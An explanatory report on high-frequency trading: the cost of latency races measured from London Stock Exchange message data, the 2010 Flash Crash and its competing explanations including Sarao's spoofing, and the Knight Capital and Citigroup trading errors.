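Exchanges could in theory end the race by changing how they process orders. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, which would execute all orders from a short interval together. But exchanges make money from the race. According to Budish, American stock exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade, because they compete so hard on fees, while their sales of speed technology bring in more than $1 billion a year. In his later model with Robin Lee and Shim, the first exchange to switch would win business and make a profit, but its rivals could then copy it, and none of them would have any speed left to sell. Each exchange can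 foresee this, so they may all prefer to leave the market as it is.

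## What do investors pay for the race, and what do they gain?

In London in 2015, the race for speed cost investors about 50p on every £10,000 they traded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) calculated this from the London Stock Exchange's message records in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Automated trading had made trading much cheaper for investors, but most of that saving came in the 1990s and early 2000s, before firms competed over microseconds.

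### Finding the losers of a race

If five firms try to buy the same stale offer, the order book records one trade. The four failed orders never enter the book, so the record looks the same as if only one firm had tried.

The exchange has a record of the losers because it answers every message. Most snipers send an immediate-or-cancel order, which trades at once or not at all, and the exchange notifies them if the order expires without trading. A market maker that cancels too late gets an error message.

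Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all of these messages for the 350 largest British companies. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the message leaves the trading firm's control.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when:

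- at least two participants sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book
- at least one of them was trying to trade, while the others were trying to trade or cancel
- at least one succeeded and at least one failed
- the messages arrived at "the same time"

The last condition needed a practical test for "the same time", because a precise enough clock can separate any two messages. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to react. A message that arrives 100 microseconds after another therefore can't be a response to it. For each race, the researchers calculated the window in which a response was impossible. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

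Coincidence explains almost none of the races. In an average FTSE 100 share (one of the 100 largest companies), chance alone would put two relevant messages within 200 microseconds of each other about 1.4 times a day, but there were 537 races a day.

### Who wins and who pays

Each FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute, while shares in the next 250 companies averaged one every seven minutes each. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average gap was 79 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived second, but the exchange's equipment happened to process it faster.

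In an average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading by value.

Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both race wins and race losses. Four of them mostly sniped, while the other two also acted as market makers on a large scale. The table shows each group's share of FTSE 100 races.

| Firms | Races won | Race volume in which they took a quote | Race volume in which their own quote was taken |
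|---|---|---|---|
| Four that mostly snipe | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two that do both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

In the simplest version of the theory, the market maker is as fast as the snipers. In London, though, slower firms posted most of the quotes that snipers hit, and they tried to cancel in fewer than 8 per cent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with about 35 per cent for the top six firms. Perhaps the slower firms usually learned that a quote was stale only after someone had traded against it.

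Speed gave market makers little protection. Even after counting the spread they earned, the top six firms lost 1.7 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) on quotes that others took in races, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Outside races, both groups made a small profit.

### What half a basis point means

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price the winner paid with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest amount a price can change), or roughly £2 in total. Across the whole sample, 29 per cent of races showed a loss after ten seconds, so the signals that start races are less reliable than the theory assumes.

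These small sums came to £132,000 a day across about 71,000 races. This is 0.42 basis points of all trading in the sample, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. The second figure is the better measure of what ordinary investors pay, because in the theory they bear the cost of the races. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a short NBER summary of the research, gives 0.53 as a share of all trading, but the correct figure is 0.42.

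Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares when the midpoint is £10.00, so the purchase is worth about £10,000. The average cost of trading in the London data was about 3.2 basis points, measured from the midpoint, so the investor pays about £3.20 more than the shares are worth at that moment. About 53p of this covers what market makers lose in races. Without races the cost would be about £2.67, or 17 per cent less.

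An individual would hardly notice 53p. A group of funds trading £1 billion would pay £53,400.

The 17 per cent figure is calculated, because nobody has stopped the races and measured the effect. It assumes that competition would force market makers to pass the whole saving on to investors.

Aquilina and colleagues also report that races account for about a third of the spread, which seems to conflict with 17 per cent. The difference is that the larger figure ignores the spread that market makers collect during a race. In an average FTSE 100 share, the price moves about 5 basis points against the market maker in a race, but the market maker has earned about 3 from the sniper, so the net loss is 2. Races make up 23 per cent of volume, and the other 77 per cent has to cover the loss:

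2 × 0.23 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.6 basis points

That is about 20 per cent of a 3-point spread. The figure for the whole sample is lower, at 17 per cent, because races matter less in smaller companies' shares.

### How much depends on the definition of a race

The results change a good deal with the length of the window in which messages count as simultaneous.

| Window | Share of trading volume in races | Cost as a share of all trading, in basis points | Fall in the cost of liquidity without races |
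|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A long window includes races between firms with slower equipment, which also cost market makers money. But 3 milliseconds is plenty of time for a firm to see the first trade and respond, so some of these "races" are probably just one trade following another. The main estimate avoids this problem but misses some real races.

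In about 12 per cent of races, someone had improved the best price less than 100 microseconds earlier, and the racers were competing to accept that new offer rather than a stale quote. This could happen when a pension fund wants to trade soon and its execution program offers an attractive price. The fund may be happy to sell at that price, even though the race looks the same in the data as one over a stale quote.

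### The $5 billion estimate

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in British shares. Applying the same rate of 0.42 basis points to share trading worldwide, they estimate $4.8 billion for 2018, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile and trading heavy, is about $7 billion.

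The method works well within the London sample, where race profits rose and fell with daily trading volume, which alone explained 81 per cent of the variation. But this doesn't show that the same rate applies in New York or Shanghai. About $2.8 billion of the $4.8 billion estimate comes from the three largest American exchange groups, and the researchers had no message data from any of them.

The American rate could well be higher, because shares there trade on many more venues and a price change on one can make quotes stale on all the others. The total also leaves out futures, currencies, government bonds and off-exchange share trading.

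Other problems push the estimate up. Some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volume they report, although these races require continuous trading. The global total also covers nearly every exchange, presumably including Taiwan's, which ran batch auctions until 2020 and so should have had few such races in 2018.

Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their result as a guide to the scale of the problem. It is reasonable to conclude that the race is worth billions of dollars a year, but the $5 billion figure is a rough estimate.

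Budish and his colleagues hoped that regulators elsewhere would repeat their London study, and published their method for that purpose. Aldridge's survey, written in September 2026, still relies on the London data for its direct evidence on races. The best available figure for the cost is therefore more than ten years old and comes from one exchange. Budish also helped develop the theory that the study supports, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

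### What automation saved investors

The best-known evidence for the benefits comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, a specialist (the exchange's official market maker for a share) was responsible for publishing the share's best prices, and clerks typed them in by hand and could barely keep up. If a new order improved the best price and no clerk had typed it in within 30 seconds, software published it.

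The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published each new best price immediately. This made it much easier for trading programs to respond to the current price. Six shares switched on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used the staggered start in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* to compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't. The comparison matters because share prices rose and markets became calmer that spring, which could have narrowed spreads anyway. The researchers followed 1,082 shares from December 2002 to July 2003. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they used the number of electronic messages per dollar traded as a proxy for algorithmic trading.

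Message traffic rose by about half in the most active shares. Among the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the midpoint and the best quoted price narrowed by 0.50 basis points, and the cost investors actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points. This saved them 17 cents on a $10,000 trade, or about 5 per cent of the average cost in those shares between 2001 and 2005. The offers at the best price became slightly smaller, but not enough to cancel the gain.

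Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect of algorithmic trading in the shares of small companies. Most of these shares made the switch on the last day, so there was little to compare them with.

Investors gained because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Those losses probably fell because programs could update their quotes before someone traded against them. Market makers kept part of the saving, and their revenue per trade rose, at least at first. Quotes also became more informative, according to the abstract of the final paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

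The 2003 result concerns algorithmic trading in general, including the execution programs that funds use. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) examines HFT specifically. Nasdaq provided data on trades in 120 stocks from 2008 and 2009 and marked the trades that involved any of 26 HFT firms.

They used a statistical model to split each price movement into a permanent part, which they treated as new information, and a temporary part, treated as error. If a large sale pushes a share from $10.00 to $9.97 and the price soon recovers, the three-cent fall counts as error. A firm that buys at $9.97 helps correct the error and gives the seller a better price than they would otherwise have received.

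Overall, HFT firms traded in the direction of permanent price changes and against temporary pricing errors. This also held on the most volatile days, though it may not hold during extreme price moves within a day. Their trades predicted price changes over the next three or four seconds.

The benefit came from orders that traded against other people's offers, at a cost to those people. HFT firms' own standing offers tended to lose money to better-informed traders, but the spread and the exchange's rebates more than covered these losses.

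The data leave out HFT by large banks such as Goldman Sachs, because Nasdaq couldn't separate it from the banks' other trading. They also can't show how prices would have behaved without HFT.

### How both findings can be true

Hendershott and colleagues compared fast electronic quotes with quotes that people typed, while Aquilina and colleagues compared a market full of races with a hypothetical market without them. Updating quotes by computer can therefore be a great improvement on typing them by hand, even if the last few microseconds of speed are a waste.

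When a price updates immediately instead of up to 30 seconds late, investors get a price they can use, and the update helps market makers avoid losses. In a London race, without the winner, another firm would usually have corrected the price less than 200 microseconds later. The winner still took all the profit from the race, although no investor could benefit from having the right price that much sooner.

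Some of the improvement in prices that Brogaard and colleagues measured may come from the race itself. A firm that snipes a stale quote trades in the direction of a permanent price change, so they count the trade in their model as helping prices adjust. Aquilina and colleagues count the same trade as a cost to the market maker. Both descriptions are correct, but only the first firm to react is needed to correct the price, and the others increase the spending on speed without adding to the benefit.

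Hendershott and colleagues warned as early as 2008 that algorithmic trading could lead to an "unproductive arms race" between market makers and the traders who pick off their quotes.

Subtracting the 2003 saving from the 2015 cost would be wrong, because the saving came from Autoquote, a single step in the automation of one American exchange, while the 0.53 basis points is an estimate of the whole cost of races in London twelve years later. Nobody has measured the total saving and the total cost in the same market at the same time.

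Making all HFT more expensive can hurt investors. Brogaard and colleagues cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan in which a change to an exchange's message fees led HFT firms to cut their activity sharply. Spreads widened, and trading became more expensive for small investors and others. This is consistent with the fees discouraging market making as well as sniping.

The most recent evidence comes from Taiwan, which replaced its batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. According to Aldridge, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that liquidity improved significantly in the shares of small and medium-sized companies and that their prices became more efficient. Large companies' prices became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the shares of the smaller companies.

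## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about 25 minutes. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index traded in Chicago, while a fund company's execution program was selling 75,000 contracts. That program followed a simple fixed rule, and nobody has shown that learning programs played any part.

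The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Its times are in New York time, an hour ahead of Chicago.

### The sale of 75,000 contracts

Investors had been worrying about Greek government debt since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing buy orders for the E-mini had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

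At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted gains on the futures to offset its losses if share prices kept falling. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day since the start of the year.

The company set its program to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration. Selling in proportion to volume is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The company had sold as many contracts once in the previous 12 months, using human traders and programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

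HFT firms were among the first buyers and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold much more than that, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those few minutes, and the price fell by about 3 per cent.

By 2:45 there were few other buyers left, and HFT firms were mostly buying from and reselling to each other. The CFTC and SEC called this a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holding grew by only about 200 contracts. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds.

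### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The fund company's program alone had been selling an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute.

At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic halted the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain how it works in *The Flash Crash* (2017). Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buy orders are waiting, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange's computer stops matching orders. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

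Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to put new orders in the book. The timing fits that explanation, but we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. CME was also defending its own safeguards.

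### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to the stock market in New York. They bought the cheap futures and at the same time sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or the individual shares in the index. According to CME Group's own account of the day, the E-mini's price fell slightly before SPY's.

A separate crisis then began in individual shares and continued after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many market makers had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was going on. This is prudent for one firm, but many firms stopped at about the same time. Some went back to trading by hand and couldn't keep up. Dealers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent those orders to the exchanges, where hardly anyone was buying.

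In some shares, the only orders left to trade against were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices because they must always quote both a buying and a selling price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent each, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for $99,999.99 each.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. However, over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

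Funds that track a basket of shares were hit especially hard. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Madhavan, who found that the funds that fell to stub-quote prices were those whose trading was split among many venues. This helps explain why some funds collapsed and others didn't, but not why the market fell.

### Why the program sped up

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume treats every trade as a sign of demand, even trades between firms that don't intend to keep what they buy. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), a set of conference slides, describes how this hot-potato trading sped up the sale.

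Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. Let m be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands before reaching someone who keeps it. The volume in each minute is then:

volume this minute = 20,000 + 0.09 × m × volume last minute

The program sells directly to final buyers if m is 1, while each contract passes through nine fast traders first if m is 10. The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute.

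| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,610 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 2,975 | 4,878 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,139 | 6,190 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,212 | 7,371 |
| Eventually | 1,978 | 3,273 | 18,000 |

With m at 10, the program sells almost four times as much in the fifth minute as with m at 1, although the other 20,000 contracts a minute are the same in both cases. If m is more than about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), the pace of selling never levels off and rises until the sale is complete.

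The real m is unknown and must have varied from second to second. Volume was also rising for other reasons, including arbitrage and ordinary selling, and the program responded to that too. Still, volume can be misleading, as it was in the 14 seconds before the pause. A 9 per cent rule would require another 2,430 sales in response to 27,000 contracts of trading, even though the fast traders had bought only about 200 contracts net.

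A minimum price would have broken the loop, and so would a cap on the number of contracts sold per minute.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides. Traders in the E-mini have no official labels, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour. They counted an account as an intermediary if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash:

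- it traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day
- its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume
- its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 per cent of its daily volume from where it ended

To count as an intermediary, an account that traded 10,000 contracts a day had to finish within about 500 contracts of where it started and typically stay within 50 of its closing position. The 16 most active intermediaries were classified as "High Frequency Traders", and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as "Market Makers". A High Frequency Trader traded about 30 times as often as a Market Maker.

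The researchers kept each intermediary in its group on 6 May, regardless of how it traded that day. Otherwise, a firm that bought heavily while others were selling would have dropped out of the group, and the group would have looked less helpful than it was.

Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers absorbed much of the selling. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days studied, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the low, investors trading for longer than the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. A mixed group that the researchers call Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, probably because many of them were arbitrageurs who could sell shares at the same time.

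Both groups of intermediaries bought at first as the price fell. Shortly before the pause, the fast accounts sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning they accepted other traders' standing offers to buy. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. In the three days before the crash, the fast accounts tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell when it fell, which fits with sniping stale quotes. Ordinary market makers did the reverse. Of the two groups, only the market makers changed their pattern during the crash.

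On 6 May the fast traders followed their usual strategy of keeping their holdings small, and didn't panic. The strategy had caused no obvious trouble on the previous three days, but this time other traders were selling far more than the fast traders were willing to hold, so the fast traders resold what they bought.

The blame assigned to high-frequency traders changed across drafts of the same study. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made volatility worse. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that HFT "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of others. The abstract of the published version says only that the fast accounts' trading pattern did not change. The authors also warn that their comparison of holdings and prices doesn't show which caused the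 other.

The records also cover only completed trades, so they leave out orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them. During the crash, 99 per cent of the buy orders disappeared, and these records can't show who withdrew them.

The CFTC and SEC based part of the joint report's account of the futures market on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the paper does not independently confirm the report.

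### Was the large sale to blame?

On the day the joint report came out, CME Group disputed its focus on the fund company. It argued that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, and other traders couldn't see how much it still planned to sell.

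These figures are compatible with the joint report. The CFTC and SEC found that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000 sold during the recovery. A share below 5 per cent also fits a rule of selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the old volume is only 4.5 per cent of the new.

The sale is better compared with the trading of investors who meant to keep their positions than with total volume, which was inflated by fast traders passing the same contracts around. According to the CFTC and SEC, such investors sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 of those contracts, more than the whole difference of about 30,000. Without it, these investors would have sold about 45,000 contracts and bought 50,000, although some of the buyers probably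 came only because the price had fallen.

CME's point about the recovery is harder to answer. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and another 40,000 in roughly the next six, while the price rose. The market could evidently absorb even faster selling once buyers had returned. The sale therefore explains well where the pressure came from, but not why so few people were willing to buy at 2:45.

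One possible reason, mentioned by Kirilenko and colleagues, comes from a 2016 paper by Menkveld and Yueshen on the fund company's trades. They argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If arbitrageurs stopped buying futures, sellers would have lacked buyers. This would explain the sudden final drop, but not the thin order book before the sale began.

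### Delayed data and one-sided trading

Other explanations start with buyers withdrawing. According to FIA, a futures industry association, staff had not yet found the exact causes when the regulators' advisory committee first met in May 2010, but they were looking at delays in market data, among other things.

When trading is very heavy, the consolidated feed can fall further behind the direct feeds than usual. A firm that compares the two then sees differences that make no sense, and its programs may be set to stop trading until someone has checked the data. This could explain why some market makers left the share market. It doesn't explain the fall in the E-mini well, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange and was already falling before the worst of the trouble in shares. The CFTC and SEC concluded that the delays influenced some firms' decisions but were not the main cause of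 the crash.

Nanex, a market data company, also disputed the fund company's role. It argued that the company's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, so the program could only have sold to people who chose to buy from it. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Their count is more convincing because they had studied the seller's trading in detail.

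Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked at the balance between buying and selling, since one-sided selling may mean that the sellers know something other traders don't. In a 2011 study that Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, they found abnormal levels of this "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash.

That would explain why buyers were already leaving at 2:30, before the fund company had sold anything. It doesn't explain why the collapse came at 2:45 and not an hour earlier. The quick recovery also suggests that most sellers didn't know anything important, because if they had, prices should have stayed low. But market makers may still have left because they feared bad news, even though none came.

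### The case of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old day trader from Hounslow in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. According to Fortune (2015), this was the first time American regulators had alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash.

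Suppose a spoofer places orders to sell thousands of contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like many sellers and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys cheaply, cancels the large orders and sells when the price recovers. CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleged that Sarao had begun designing an automated system for this in June 2009. He used a modified version of commercial trading software and entered some orders by hand, according to FIA (2015). His program also followed fixed rules, moving his orders whenever the price moved to keep them close enough for others to see but unlikely to trade.

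The CFTC (2015) alleged that this contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. By its account, his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders in the E-mini's order book on 6 May.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including 6 May 2010.

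Sarao's orders may explain some of the imbalance in the book that afternoon, and a market maker that saw so many apparent sellers had a reason to buy less. But there was no comparable crash on the other 11 days. According to the criminal complaint (reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*), he stopped using the program at about 2:40, roughly five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. His guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market that day, but not how much this contributed to the crash.

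### How long the explanations took

Five days after the crash, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "we don't know" was not an acceptable answer. His *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* called for an explanation "immediately". Regulators published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* a week later, but took almost five months to complete the full report, according to the dates in Schapiro and Gensler's joint statement.

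| Explanation | Published | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed data and the withdrawal of market makers, as possible factors | May 2010 | Less than a month |
| The large sale, made worse by fast traders | October 2010 | Almost five months |
| One-sided order flow | 2011 | About a year |
| Split trading in funds | 2012 | About two years |
| Spoofing by Sarao | April 2015 | Almost five years |
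| A breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY | 2016 | About six years |

Part of the delay came from the lack of a single record covering all share trading, which was spread across many venues. Staff had to collect the data separately and put the events in order. All E-mini trades, by contrast, took place on one exchange, which could give the CFTC the account behind each one.

When the joint report came out, Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Sarao was not publicly named until more than four years later. The exchange had records of his orders, but he had cancelled most of them, so a study of completed trades would have missed those.

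## What happens when one firm's program or order goes wrong?

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong box, and a program sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. Both programs followed fixed rules to carry out orders that people had placed, so these were failures of algorithmic trading in general rather than high-frequency trading in particular.

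### The server that missed an update

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The program that failed was a router, which takes an incoming "parent" order and sends it to exchanges as a series of smaller "child" orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the fault went back nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
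- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete to a different place in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
- In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
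- From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed.

When the scheme opened on 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 300 shares, Power Peg would buy them in lots of 100 and then keep buying, because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the order was complete, but that information never reached the router.

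The old code handled 212 customer orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order. (A press release from the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders the router sent, but the formal findings count 4 million trades.) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

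In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Other investors who traded those stocks that morning got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

### What Knight's staff saw and did

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, some customers' orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to send automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff had received 97 of these emails by the time the market opened.

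Nobody acted on the emails because Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. A message that Power Peg was disabled could also easily have looked harmless, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by monitoring these emails or by having a second person check the installation.

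Once the market opened, senior staff saw on Knight's main risk monitor that a large position was building up in an account for trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitor didn't display it, sent no automatic alert, and had no connection to the router that could have stopped the buildup. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

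The monitor also ran late and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change was a reasonable first guess, but it made things worse because orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and these now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

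Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the cause. Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This average is the simplest estimate of what a delay cost, but it probably overstates the cost of the first few minutes.

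Knight's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, so it would have had to reverse many of its trades at worse prices. If the router traded at a steady pace and prices moved in proportion to its position, running for twice as long would have doubled both the number of shares and the price distortion, which would have quadrupled the loss. The table compares the two assumptions, with the total loss fixed at $460 million in both.

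| Time until someone stops the router | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if it grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

On the second assumption, the 45th minute alone would have cost about $20 million. The true pattern is unknown. The attempted fix must have changed the pace at some point, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. On either assumption, stopping the router after ten minutes would have saved the firm more than $350 million.

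### The $444 billion basket

At Citigroup, the selling software worked as the firm expected. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. One tool for building a list of shares to sell was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the sale directly into the desk's order system, which accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, which made the list of shares worth $444 billion.

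The trader checked the total in a field that depended on an outside source of prices. That source was down, and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the right number. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all at once.

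One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. It should have shown the size of the mistake, but it too relied on the missing market data, so it produced only a message, at the bottom of the list, that the system could not find the value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

The table shows what happened to the basket.

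| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling program | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic checks after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket but could not stop all of it, because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, so 349 orders could all have stayed within it and still added up to almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. Citigroup had not extended this block to London, where it would have cancelled the whole basket.

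The execution program limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sale over the day. It sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion in the 14 minutes it ran. If the trader had chosen to sell everything at once, much more could have reached the market before anyone reacted.

### How the mistake reached the market

Within five minutes of the first sales, a share index for continental Europe fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Fortune (2022) reported falls of about 3 per cent in the main French and Dutch indices and more than 5 per cent in Belgium's. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 per cent but soon recovered most of the loss. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the total drop in European share values at €300 billion, about $315 billion at the time.

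This is more than 200 times the value of the shares that Citigroup sold. The ratio can be this large because the latest price determines the value of all of a company's shares, including the vast majority that nobody is trading. If a few sales push the price down by 5 per cent, the whole company is worth 5 per cent less on paper until the price recovers.

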